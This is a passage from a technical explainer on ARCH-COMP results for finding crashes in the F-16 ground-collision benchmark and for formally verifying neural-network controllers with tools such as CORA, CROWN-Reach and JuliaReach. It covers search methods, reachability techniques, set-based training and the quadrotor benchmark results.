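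By 2024 the initial set was different. The roll range had stayed the same, but the other two had moved:

| | 2019 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial roll (degrees) | 36 to 51 | 36 to 51 |
| Initial pitch (degrees) | −97.2 to −90 | −72 to −63 |
| Initial yaw (degrees) | 45 to 67.5 | −67.5 to −22.5 |
| Trials per tool | 50 | 10 |
| Maximum simulations per trial | 300 | 1,500 |

*ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes since the 2023 edition, and the F-16's ranges are not among them. The organisers therefore probably changed the ranges in one of the four editions from 2020 to 2023. None of the reports from 2024 onwards gives a reason, though avoiding the division by zero would have been a good one.

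Crashes became much easier to find after the pitch range changed. In 2019, 15,000 random starts produced none, but since 2024 several tools have routinely found one within about 150 simulations. The new range should have made crashes rarer, because an aircraft loses less height when it pulls out of a shallower dive. By the pull-up formula from the previous section, an aircraft pulling out at 540 feet per second and 5 g loses about 2,250 feet from 97.2 degrees, about 2,020 feet from a vertical dive, 1,440 feet from 72 degrees and 1,160 feet from 63 degrees.

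Something else must also have changed, and the starting altitude is the most likely candidate. None of the four reports gives the starting altitude or speed. The original 3,600 feet should be enough to recover from even the steepest dives in the present range. The example in Ψ-TaLiRo's documentation starts at 2,330 feet. From there, allowing for the speed gained in the dive, the aircraft has only about 1.3 seconds to level its wings and build up to 5 g if it starts at 72 degrees, and about 1.8 seconds at 63 degrees. It is therefore plausible that only the steepest and most banked dives from this altitude end in a crash.

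A starting altitude of 2,330 feet would not fit the 2019 results. An aircraft diving vertically from that height must begin a 5-g pull-up within about 0.4 seconds to avoid the ground, so random search would have been unlikely to miss the crashes. The 2019 aircraft probably started higher, or perhaps slower. In any case, the rise from 7 successes in 50 trials to 10 in 10 does not measure progress in the tools.

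### The results from 2024 to 2026

| Edition | Methods that found a crash in all ten trials | Average simulations needed | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 1.0 to 155.6 | no crash in ten trials |
| 2025 | 4 | 1.0 to 388.5 | same result, carried over |
| 2026 | 4 | 45.9 to 388.5 | same result, carried over |

In 2024, FReaK needed only one simulation to find a crash in every trial. Moonlight, a program for monitoring requirements, needed 21 on average. Its developers paired it with a form of Bayesian optimisation that works in several small regions at once. OD, which trains a diffusion model like those used for images to generate dangerous starting conditions, averaged 111.5 simulations, and ConBO-LS averaged 123.0. The other two successful methods averaged 70.5 and 155.6.

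*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) gives averages of 1.0 for FReaK, 123.0 for ConBO-LS, and 171.9 and 388.5 for two others. FReaK did not take part in 2026, when the averages were 45.9, 123.0, 147.0 and 388.5. The ConBO-LS figure comes from the same runs in all three editions, and the 388.5 in 2026 is probably also repeated from 2025, so the three editions contain fewer independent experiments than the table suggests. GLLMPro, which first took part in 2026 and uses the language model GPT-5 to propose test inputs, has no reported result for the F-16.

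These averages are a poor guide to which method is best because they count only simulations, not the time it takes to train a surrogate or for an engineer to study the model. The results also omit the simulations that FlexiFal's developers ran to choose the size of its initial data set by trial and error.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. Nobody ran uniform random search on the F-16 in the 2024 and 2025 editions, so it is unclear how much the more sophisticated methods improve on it. On some other benchmarks, they do only slightly better than random search, or worse. For one automatic gearbox requirement, for example, random search needed 7.6 simulations on average and ConBO-LS needed 9.7.

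How rare the crashes are can be estimated roughly from the ConBO-LS results. ConBO-LS needed a median of 125 simulations to find a crash, and the first 100 in each trial were initial samples, so at least five of the ten trials found no crash in those samples. If ConBO-LS draws them uniformly, fewer than about 1.5 per cent of starts lead to a crash, with 95 per cent confidence. Yaw has no effect, so only roll and pitch matter. If the crashing starts filled a rectangle in one corner of the roll and pitch range, and made up 1.5 per cent of it, the rectangle would measure 1.8 degrees of roll by 1.1 degrees of pitch.

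FReaK's result is puzzling because, if at most 1.5 per cent of starts crash, ten random first attempts would almost never all find a crash. FReaK may begin at a corner of the range, where a crash is most likely, or it may not count the simulations used to build its first surrogate. It may also have run the model with other settings. Khandait does not say which explanation is correct. Anyone who had worked through the physics of the dive could have tried the corner first and might have matched FReaK's score, so a perfect result here is weak evidence for Koopman surrogates in general.

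### How far to trust a reported crash

In principle, a crash is the easiest result in this field to check. The tool reports three angles, and anyone with the same model can rerun the simulation with them. Since 2021, the organisers have had a program that does this and checks that each reported input is within the permitted range, that it breaks the requirement, and that the robustness value agrees with the verdict.

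The program does not support the F-16. The organisers planned to add it after the 2024 edition and again after the 2025 edition, but in 2026 Khandait and colleagues listed it among the tasks they had not had time for. The check matters because it failed to confirm some of the violations that the tool FalCAuN reported for other benchmarks, since FalCAuN ignores part of what happens between its sampling points.

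Still, the reported F-16 crashes are probably not all mistakes. Groups in Finland, the United States, Britain, Italy and Austria found them with different search programs, so a bug in one program would not explain the others' results. An error common to all of them would have to come from the shared model or its settings. The missing starting altitude is a real weakness here. If one team started at 3,600 feet and another at 2,330, they solved different problems, and the published averages would not show it.

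A confirmed crash would settle whether the aircraft can crash from the competition's initial set, but a guided search that finds no crash is even weaker evidence of safety than a random search that finds none. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that guided methods are fast because they concentrate their simulations in promising places. A crash may lie in the places they neglect, so 1,500 guided simulations without a crash show only that the method used did not find one. The 3/N rule does not apply to such a search, because the runs are not independent random samples.

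### Why did Part-X find nothing?

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to estimate what share of the search space violates the requirement, even when the search has found no violations. One of them worked at Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16.

The method divides the range of starting angles into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each one. In the notation used above, it then computes two numbers for each box:

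lowest plausible value = min over the box of m(x) − z · s(x)

highest plausible value = max over the box of m(x) + z · s(x)

The factor z sets the confidence level and is about 2 for 95 per cent. Part-X classifies the box as safe if the lowest plausible value is above zero, and as violating if the highest is below zero. Otherwise it cuts the box into smaller ones and simulates more starts there. At the end it estimates the violating share of the whole range, with lower and upper confidence bounds.

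A single Gaussian process for the whole range fits poorly if the robustness value varies slowly in one region and quickly in another, or jumps where the controller switches phase. Separate models for each box handle this better, and Part-X assumes only that the value is locally continuous. But the two plausible values come from the fitted model, which Part-X samples at random points to estimate them, so their accuracy depends on the fit. A box can look safe even though the true altitude is low in a small patch, if no simulation landed there.

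In the competition, Part-X could use up to 2,000 simulations per trial on the F-16. It found no crash in ten trials, and its lower and upper bounds on the share of starts that crash were both exactly zero. ConBO-LS found a crash in each of its ten trials. Where the lowest altitude changes continuously with the start, any start that leads below ground level is surrounded by others that do the same, so the share must be above zero even though a single start has no volume.

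The two methods may have run different versions of the model, but this is less likely than it would be for rival teams, because ConBO-LS and Part-X belong to the same toolbox and the same people submitted both sets of results. A failure of Part-X is more plausible, since it clearly failed elsewhere in the same competition.

One requirement is that the gearbox must not leave second gear too soon after entering it. With the constrained inputs, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, after 66.5 simulations on average, but its bounds on the share of inputs that violate the requirement were again both zero. Random search also found a violation in all ten trials, after 74.1 simulations on average, which suggests that the share is about 1.3 per cent. For a requirement on five cars following one another, Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials with one type of input and in all ten with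 the other, but reported a share of zero both times.

The bounds can also be too high. For a limit on engine speed, Part-X estimated that between 11.6 and 27.7 per cent of inputs broke the limit. Random search took 18.8 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 5 per cent. The organisers declined to analyse the Part-X results in depth.

On this evidence, the violating share could be around 1 per cent even when Part-X reports zero, and the region from which the F-16 crashes is probably no larger than that. Part-X could miss this region if the first simulations in a box all bottomed out several hundred feet up, with minimum altitudes that varied smoothly with pitch and roll. The Gaussian process would then predict safe altitudes throughout the box with little uncertainty, and Part-X would classify the box as safe without dividing it further to search the corner.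 Pedrielli and colleagues note that the estimated probability of a violation depends strongly on how severe the violation is. Such a method is most likely to miss a dive that only just reaches the ground.

### A search over altitude and speed

Outside the competition, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) searched a much larger range in *BEACON*. They kept the 2019 ranges for the three angles and also varied the starting altitude from 900 to 4,000 feet and the speed from 340 to 740 feet per second.

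BEACON combines Bayesian optimisation with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which simulates a batch of starts, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from around them. BEACON uses Bayesian optimisation to choose 20 starts to simulate in a small zone. It then centres the next zone on the average of the five starts with the lowest robustness values, extending it one standard deviation to either side in each variable. If two zones in a row bring no improvement, BEACON moves to an unexplored part of the range.

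Yancosek and Baheri ran 150 tests at each of five budgets, from 100 to 500 simulations. They measured the share of all simulations that ended in a crash, whereas the competition counts the simulations up to the first crash. The share was 84 to 90 per cent with BEACON, which combines Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached 77 to 81 per cent, and CMA-ES reached 54 per cent while using 6,442 simulations on average.

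Crashes are common in this range of starting conditions, although Yancosek and Baheri count the F-16 among the problems where violations are hard to find. From a vertical dive at 540 feet per second, the aircraft needs about 2,020 feet for a 5-g pull-up, so any such dive that starts lower ends in a crash whatever the controller does. At 740 feet per second it needs about 3,800 feet, nearly the top of the altitude range. Averaged over the permitted speeds and altitudes, roughly two-fifths of starts leave too little height for the pull-up alone, without allowing for the roll. Uniform random search, which Yancosek and Baheri did not include in their comparison, would therefore probably crash the aircraft in at least two simulations out of five.

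A high share of simulations ending in a crash also has limited value, because the first crash already refutes the requirement. An engineer would then want to know the boundary between safe and unsafe starting conditions, or whether crashes occur for more than one reason. A tool can reach 90 per cent by simulating many slight variations of the same low, fast dive.

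## How does a tool prove that a neural controller is safe in closed loop?

A proof tool over-approximates the runs from the whole initial set together, one control period at a time, whereas a crash-finding tool simulates a single start in each run. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the computed sets small, because each period starts from the slightly oversized set computed for the previous one.

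### One control period

Sample-and-hold makes the problem easier, because the tool can deal with the network and the plant in turn within each period. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the procedure behind CORA:

1. Take a set that contains every state the plant can be in when the period begins.
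2. Bound the network's output over that set. This gives a set containing every command the network could issue.
3. Combine the two into a set of pairs, each with a state x and a command u.
4. Enclose the plant's motion from all these pairs, using the equations dx/dt = f(x, u) and du/dt = 0. The second equation holds the command constant.
5. Compare the result with the specification, drop the command, and start the next period from the set of final states.

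Step 4 produces one set containing the possible states at the end of the period and a larger set covering every moment within it. The tool needs the larger set because a vehicle could hit an obstacle between the controller's readings. If the specification is to avoid a region, none of the larger sets may touch that region. For a specification that requires the vehicle to be in a goal region at a deadline, the whole set at that time must lie inside the goal.

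Long runs with short control periods are especially hard to verify. In the competition's pole-balancing benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 periods. In 2026, CORA was the only tool to prove anything about this benchmark, and only for an initial set cut to 40 per cent of its original width in each of the four variables, or 2.6 per cent of its original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because the control steps are so frequent.

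### Bounding the network

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result, z. A common choice is the *ReLU*, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If the tool has shown that z is positive over the whole current set, the output is exactly z, and if z is always negative, the output is exactly zero. The tool has to approximate only when the range of z includes zero, where the function has a kink.

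Suppose z lies between −1 and 3. The output then never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve:

output ≤ 0.75 (z + 1)

It also never falls below zero or below z. These three lines form a triangle around the true curve. Many tools replace the two lower lines with a single line parallel to the upper one, 0.75z, which gives

output = 0.75z + 0.375 + e, where e is between −0.375 and 0.375

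This band has twice the area of the triangle, but it turns the neuron into a linear function plus a bounded error, which takes little computation to pass on to the next layer.

Kochdumper and colleagues also use a parabola, which can fit more tightly than a line. For this range the parabola is 3/16 (z + 1)², and the error lies between about −0.19 and 0.33, so the band is 0.52 high instead of 0.75. The gain is greatest when the range is symmetric about zero. Between −2 and 2, for example, the parabola halves the height of the band.

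Other networks use smooth S-shaped activation functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. For these, Kochdumper and colleagues fit a parabola to ten sample points and then measure the error on a much finer grid. The error could be larger between grid points, but the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25 and that of a hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1. A fine enough grid therefore limits how much larger the error can be, and they choose the spacing so that the extra error is at most 0.001.

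A tool can analyze a ReLU network without approximation by considering two separate cases for each neuron whose range includes zero. But in the worst case this produces 2^v sets for a network with v neurons. Each VerticalCAS network has 100 neurons in its hidden layers, so a single pass through one network could produce about 10^30 sets.

### Enclosing the plant's motion

The plant's equations rarely have a solution that one can write down, so tools approximate the motion with polynomials. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. For angles x between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, for instance,

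sin x = x − x³/6 + e, where e is between −0.0003 and 0.0003

In a Taylor model of a plant, the polynomial gives the state at each time as a function of the starting state. The model therefore shows which final state each starting state leads to, as well as the range of final states.

A *zonotope* is a set defined by a centre and a list of directions. Each point in the set is the centre plus a multiple of each direction, and the multiples, called *factors*, range independently from −1 to 1. Boxes and parallelograms are zonotopes. All zonotopes are convex, meaning they have no dents, so they fit curved sets poorly.

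A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of the factors. With one factor α, the points (α, α²) trace a piece of a parabola, which has no area, while the smallest upright box around it has an area of 2. Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, so this step need not add any error. The errors come from replacing the activation functions and the plant's equations with polynomials, and from simplifying the sets when they get too complicated.

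Most tools obtain their polynomials from Taylor expansions, which are most accurate near a single point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that these expansions can be very inaccurate when the set is wide. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero. On the range from −4 to 4, its worst error is 0.82 at degree 4 and about 700 at degree 32, although the sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1. Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole range have a worst error of 0.031 at degree 4 and less than 10⁻¹⁰ at degree 32.

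This probably explains few of the failures in the competition, because the published initial sets are so small that a Taylor expansion is accurate across them. Xie and Alanwar ran published versions of the cruise-control and cart-on-a-spring benchmarks in discrete time and proved the specification with both kinds of polynomial, which gave nearly identical sets. For one of the cart's controllers, the Taylor version failed only when the initial set was 76 times its published width, and the Chebyshev version at 102 times.

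### Losing the link between state and command

A tool can bound both the network and the plant tightly and still get a useless result. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) warned that simply chaining a program that bounds the network's outputs to one that bounds the plant's states leads to large overestimates. An example with a one-variable plant shows why.

Let the plant be dx/dt = u and the controller u = −x. The controller reads x every half second, and x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. Over one period x changes by 0.5u, so

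new x = x + 0.5u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x

The true range halves in every period. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with sets, stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It records that x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and that u is between −1.1 and −0.9, and then adds the extremes:

lowest new x = 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35

highest new x = 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65

The true range is 0.45 to 0.55. To reach 0.35, the plant would have to start at 0.9 and receive the command for 1.1, which never happens. Interval arithmetic has to allow for it because the two ranges contain no information about which command goes with which state. The width grows by a factor of 1.5 per period:

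| Periods | True width | Width by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 11.5 |

If the specification required x to stay below 2, this method would fail to prove it in the eighth period, even though x never exceeds 1.1.

The cure is to write the state as a formula instead of a range. Let α be an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then

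x = 1 + 0.1α

u = −1 − 0.1α

new x = x + 0.5u = 0.5 + 0.05α

The same α appears in both lines, so half of it cancels and the width halves, as it should. After ten periods the formula is (1 + 0.1α)/1024, which has a width of about 0.0002.

A neural network is not exactly linear, so the tool obtains something like u = −x + e, where the error e is at most, say, 0.01 in either direction. Each period adds a new error with its own symbol. The width of x now halves in each period and then grows by 0.01, so it settles at about 0.02. Feedback that stabilises the plant also shrinks the old errors, provided the tool tracks how the command depends on the state.

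*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) describes the network and the plant with linear formulas that share such symbols, and then extends the method to polynomial formulas.

Keeping every symbol takes a lot of computation. A controller with 192 neurons can add 192 new errors in each period, so tools regularly merge the smallest ones into a box, which discards their links. In a test by Xie and Alanwar, the computed sets exploded once the box that their method carried from one step to the next was about 1 wide, even though every true trajectory eventually converged to a point. This happened with every kind of polynomial they used.

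### How the tools differ

The four tools of 2026 and NNV, a Vanderbilt University program that took part in 2024 but not in 2026, combine these ingredients differently.

| Tool | Network | Plant | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Sample-and-hold |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | Sample-and-hold |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Sample-and-hold |
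| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes | Continuous |
| NNV | Star sets | CORA's methods, if the plant is nonlinear | Sample-and-hold |

CORA uses one kind of set throughout, so the sets of states and commands can share factors. The shared factors preserve the dependence between states and commands when CORA combines the sets. The tool can also refine its approximations of individual neurons automatically.

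JuliaReach has to convert between two kinds of set, Taylor models and zonotopes. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, explain that an ordinary conversion loses information about dependence in every control period, and the errors soon accumulate until the result is useless. Their algorithm, which JuliaReach uses, changes only the interface, so existing methods for plants and networks can be used unchanged. Kochdumper and colleagues, who include Schilling, still consider the loss of dependence in this conversion JuliaReach's main weakness.

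CROWN-Reach bounds each command from below and above by linear functions of the state:

A₁x + b₁ ≤ u ≤ A₂x + b₂

In the one-variable example, both functions would be −x, which would keep the link intact. For a real network, the distance between the two functions is the error. CROWN-Reach inserts these functions into the Taylor models of Flow*, an older program for plants without neural networks. It can run the network calculations on graphics processors. CROWN-Reach's developers had not published a paper on the algorithm when the 2026 results came out, so outsiders have to rely on the open-source code and a short description.

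immrax turns the problem into a single simulation of a larger system, called an *embedding system*. In the simplest version, this system has two variables for every state variable, a lower bound and an upper bound, and its equations guarantee that the true state stays between them. For dx/dt = −x, each bound obeys the same equation as x, so the distance between them shrinks as it should. A newer version replaces the box with a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides that need not line up with the axes. One simulation is fast, and immrax verified two of the cart-on-a-spring instances in about 0.04 seconds each.

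NNV's *star sets* resemble zonotopes, but linear inequalities can restrict the factors. A star set can therefore represent the triangle around a ReLU exactly, where a zonotope needs the larger band. NNV can compute either an exact or an over-approximate output set for each layer, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. Kochdumper and colleagues explain that with the exact option in closed loop, the number of sets grows quickly from period to period, so early star-set methods had to merge them into boxes, often with large over-approximation.

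The 2024 edition also included GoTube, which computes a tube that contains the trajectories with a confidence level chosen by the user. A "verified" result from GoTube is therefore statistical, whereas the other tools aim for a proof.

No method is best on every problem. In 2026, CROWN-Reach took 2.9 seconds on the cart's ReLU controller, CORA 9.0 and JuliaReach 66. On the cart's sigmoid controller, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds, CORA 4.7 and CROWN-Reach 7.1. Kochdumper and colleagues had found their method faster than all its rivals on all but two of their benchmarks, and it failed on one of those two. However, they took the rivals' times from earlier publications.

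### Splitting the initial set

When the sets grow too large, a tool can cut the initial set into smaller boxes and verify the instance by verifying every box. Splitting helps because the approximations are more accurate on smaller sets. A ReLU with inputs between −1 and 3 needs a band 0.75 high, but if a cut divides its range at zero, the neuron is exact on both sides. When a tool replaces a smooth curve with a straight line, halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter.

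The price depends on the number of variables. Cutting each of n variables into k parts produces k^n boxes:

| Benchmark | Tool | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 |

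These plants have four state variables. If all 16 variables of the full F-16 model were uncertain, halving each variable's range once would produce 65,536 boxes, and halving each range three times would produce about 280 trillion. The boxes are independent, so a tool can work on many at once, but this reduces the time only in proportion to the number of processors.

Splitting is also an inefficient way to compensate for a lost link. In the one-variable example, interval arithmetic widens every box by a factor of 1.5 per period, however small the box starts. To end with boxes no wider than 0.1, it needs 116 boxes for ten periods and 6,651 for twenty, whereas a tool that keeps the link needs one box for any number of periods.

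Tools can reduce computation by cutting the initial set only where it helps. CORA splits recursively, cutting again only the boxes it could not verify. Trapiello and colleagues use the symbols their method retains to choose which part of the initial set to cut. Xie and Alanwar tested a computationally light strategy that always halves the widest dimension. On a plant with two variables, their Taylor method needed two to four boxes, while the Chebyshev method needed one to three. They warn that the strategy approaches the full 2^n boxes per round of cuts when several directions cause problems at once.

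### Why continuous feedback is a different problem

immrax cannot yet model sample-and-hold. It assumes that the network reads the state and updates its command continuously, so its closed loop is a different system from the one that the other tools analyse, even though the plant and the network are the same.

In the one-variable example, continuous and sampled feedback can behave very differently. With continuous feedback, dx/dt = −x, so x is multiplied by e^(−T) over a time T. With sample-and-hold and a period of T, x is multiplied by 1 − T each period. When T is 0.5 seconds, these factors are 0.61 and 0.5, and both systems settle at zero. When T is 2.5 seconds, they are 0.08 and −1.5, so the continuous system still settles at zero, but the sampled one overshoots zero and ends up farther away each period. A correct safety proof for continuous feedback therefore does not apply to a digital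 controller with that period.

The difference between sampled control and continuous feedback is small when the control period is short, but it can still change the verdict. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this in 2026. With continuous feedback, immrax found an initial state, in a corner of the initial set, from which the pendulum reaches that range too late. All four results can be right, and together they suggest that the controller meets its deadline only narrowly.

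Sasaki and colleagues say the assumption also matters in the Attitude Control benchmark, but their account is inconsistent. They mark immrax's result as falsified in a table but describe the instance as verified in the text.

immrax's short computing times are also hard to compare with the others, since it solves a different problem. One could carry a proof over from continuous feedback to sample-and-hold by bounding how much the command would change within a period and treating that change as a disturbance. Sasaki and colleagues report no such calculation.

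### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Engineers can also train a network that is easier to analyse instead of improving the tools. Wendl, Koller and colleagues, some of whom also develop CORA, do this by including sets in the training (*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning with two networks. The *actor* is the controller, and the *critic* estimates the total future reward of an action. Ordinary training passes one state at a time through the actor and adjusts it to raise the critic's estimate. Set-based training passes a small box of states through the actor, with every variable uncertain by up to ε, and encloses all the resulting commands in a zonotope. It then adjusts the actor to increase, roughly,

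estimated reward of the central command − (η/ε) · ln(width of the set of commands)

The number η sets the weight given to a narrow set of commands relative to reward. A controller whose commands change sharply with small changes in the state produces a wide set and receives a penalty.

In the one-variable example, a gentler controller would be u = −0.2x. Interval arithmetic then widens the range by a factor of only 1.1 per period, so after ten periods the width is 0.5 instead of 11.5. But the gentler controller is slower. It brings x from 1 to only 0.35 in ten periods, while the original controller would reach 0.001. Wendl and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a quadrotor that moves only up and down. The variant with the strongest penalty tolerated the largest disturbances but took longer to reach its goal.

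They compared their method with ordinary training and with *adversarial training*, which trains the network on individual bad inputs. Their controllers could still be verified with up to nine times as much uncertainty in the measured state. Adversarially trained controllers did well against the type of attack they had trained on, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. This is plausibly because training on a few bad inputs doesn't push the network to behave simply over the whole box around them.

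The competition has included a test of this idea since 2024. In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has to be close to the origin six seconds later without touching a square obstacle on the way. There are two controllers of the same size, one from ordinary reinforcement learning and one from set-based training. The 2026 times were:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
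|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | 33 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the ordinary one, largely because only the ordinary one required it to split the initial set recursively. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. In a separate test by Wendl and colleagues, NNV verified only the set-trained controller, which took about 32 minutes.

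CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers safe from the competition's initial set, so the comparison isolates the difficulty of the proof well. An engineer who relied on simulation would see two working controllers and have no reason to expect one to take 180 times as long to verify. The set-trained network might have suited CORA in particular, since its training uses the same kind of zonotope calculation that CORA uses, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which work differently, also benefited.

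It is still a single task with one pair of networks. The robot has four state variables and very simple equations of motion, and only its starting position is uncertain, by 0.1 in each direction. The extra training time was moderate. For the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, or 12.4 seconds for a variant that also passes sets through the critic.

Set-based training does not guarantee a safe controller, so someone still has to verify the result, using tools that can handle the plant. Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with much more complicated dynamics. It withstood simulated attacks better than the controllers they compared it with, but the researchers could not compute a guaranteed bound because existing tools do not support Hopper's dynamics.

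## What have tools proved about the quadrotor, airplane and attitude controllers?

In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the neural controller brings the quadrotor to its target altitude. This is the strongest result for the three controllers, because the proof covers a wide initial set and the task needs active control. Also in 2026, three tools proved that the attitude controller keeps a rotating body out of a forbidden set of states, but a body with its controller switched off would also pass this test. For the airplane controller, three tools found a run that breaks the specification, though some starts in that test are already at the permitted limits.

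| | Quadrotor | Airplane | Attitude Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Neurons in hidden layers | 64, 64, 64 (sigmoid) | 100, 100, 20 (ReLU) | 64, 64, 64 (sigmoid) |
| Commands | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Control periods | 50 of 0.1 s | 20 of 0.1 s | 30 of 0.1 s |
| Initial set | Six variables from −0.4 to 0.4, the rest zero | Six variables from 0 to 1, the rest zero | Six variables, each in a range 0.01 wide |
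| Specification | Reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there | Keep sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 | Never enter a given box of states |
| CORA, 2026 | Verified, 33 s | Falsified, 6.8 s | Verified, 5.2 s |
| CROWN-Reach, 2026 | Verified, 3,466 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | Verified, 3.2 s |
| JuliaReach, 2026 | Unknown | Falsified, 1.9 s | Verified, 7.2 s |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported a result only for Attitude Control.

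### How the quadrotor model works

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors. The benchmark describes it with 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. At the start it is level and not rotating, but its position and velocity are uncertain by 0.4 in every direction. Its mass is 1.4 and gravity is 9.81, so the units are presumably kilograms, metres and seconds. It has to climb roughly a metre and then hold its altitude to within 6 centimetres.

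The network commands the roll and pitch torques and the thrust relative to the thrust needed to hover. In Sasaki and colleagues' equations, the yaw rate stays at exactly zero because the model has no yaw torque and the moments of inertia for roll and pitch are equal.

If the aircraft stayed perfectly level, its altitude h would depend only on the thrust command u₁:

m · d²h/dt² = u₁

A tool would then have to follow only two variables, altitude and vertical speed. But the network also commands torques, and the tool can bound these only approximately. The moment of inertia for roll is 0.054, so a torque error of 0.01 changes the roll rate by 0.01/0.054 ≈ 0.19 radians per second every second. If nothing corrected that error for five seconds, the aircraft would roll by

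½ · 0.185 · 5² ≈ 2.3 radians

or about 130 degrees. The real controller presumably corrects a tilt long before that. A tool that loses the link between state and command misses this correction, so its computed range of tilts grows. Once the range of pitch angles includes 90 degrees, the equations divide by zero, as they do in the F-16 model.

The specification covers only altitude. The quadrotor can satisfy it while drifting sideways at 0.4 metres per second for the whole five seconds, ending two metres from where it started. The published wording also sets no deadline for reaching the target band, so a verified result guarantees at least that the quadrotor is in the band when the five seconds end.

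### Why CORA is a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all ran on the same server, so hardware does not explain the difference. The most likely cause is how each tool approximates the network's sigmoid neurons. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report in the 2023 edition that CORA could not verify the quadrotor when it approximated every neuron with a straight line, but succeeded after automatically refining some of the approximations. In the 2022 edition, CORA used parabolas in the first layer and straight lines in the other two.

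CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use linear approximations throughout the network, so both probably face the problem that defeated the linear version of CORA. CROWN-Reach gets around it by splitting. It cuts each of the three position variables into eight parts and the forward velocity into two:

8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes

North and east position do not appear in the specification or on the right-hand side of any of the plant's equations. They can affect the altitude only because they are inputs to the network. Cutting each into eight parts would be pointless if the plant were the main difficulty, so the main difficulty is probably bounding the network.

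If all 64 of the server's processor cores were busy throughout, each box took CROWN-Reach about three and a half minutes on one core, more than six times as long as CORA needed for the entire initial set. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach could have used to speed up the network calculations.

JuliaReach could not prove the specification for the full initial set. It proved it only for starts within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4. That is 100 times narrower in each of six variables, so the volume is smaller by a factor of

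100⁶ = 10¹²

Covering the full set with boxes of this size, at 9.5 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years on one machine. JuliaReach may not need boxes this small everywhere, because its developers may not have looked for the largest set that works. But even after CROWN-Reach splits the full set, each of its boxes has about a billion times the volume of the set that JuliaReach verified.

A smaller initial set makes JuliaReach's approximation more accurate and the specification easier to satisfy. A range 100 times narrower makes the error of a straight-line approximation about 10,000 times smaller. The target band is 0.12 wide and the small initial set is only 0.008 wide in altitude, so the computed range of altitudes can grow to 15 times its starting width and still fit in the band. The full set is 0.8 wide, so its computed range has to shrink to less than a sixth of its starting width.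 JuliaReach's result shows that the controller brings a quadrotor that starts almost exactly at the origin to the right height, while CORA's shows that the controller also corrects substantial differences in the starting state.

JuliaReach's developers wrote that simulations suggested the controller was correct, but that their tool was not precise enough to prove it. CORA's proof confirms that the controller is correct.

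### How the quadrotor results changed

The network, initial set and specification have not changed since the benchmark entered the competition in 2022, so the results can be compared across years. The 2022 times are harder to compare because they predate the shared server.

| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3,943 s | 358 s | 215 s | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | 3,465 s | 3,466 s |
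| POLAR | 647 s | – | – | – |
| GoTube (90 per cent confidence) | – | – | 7.9 s | – |
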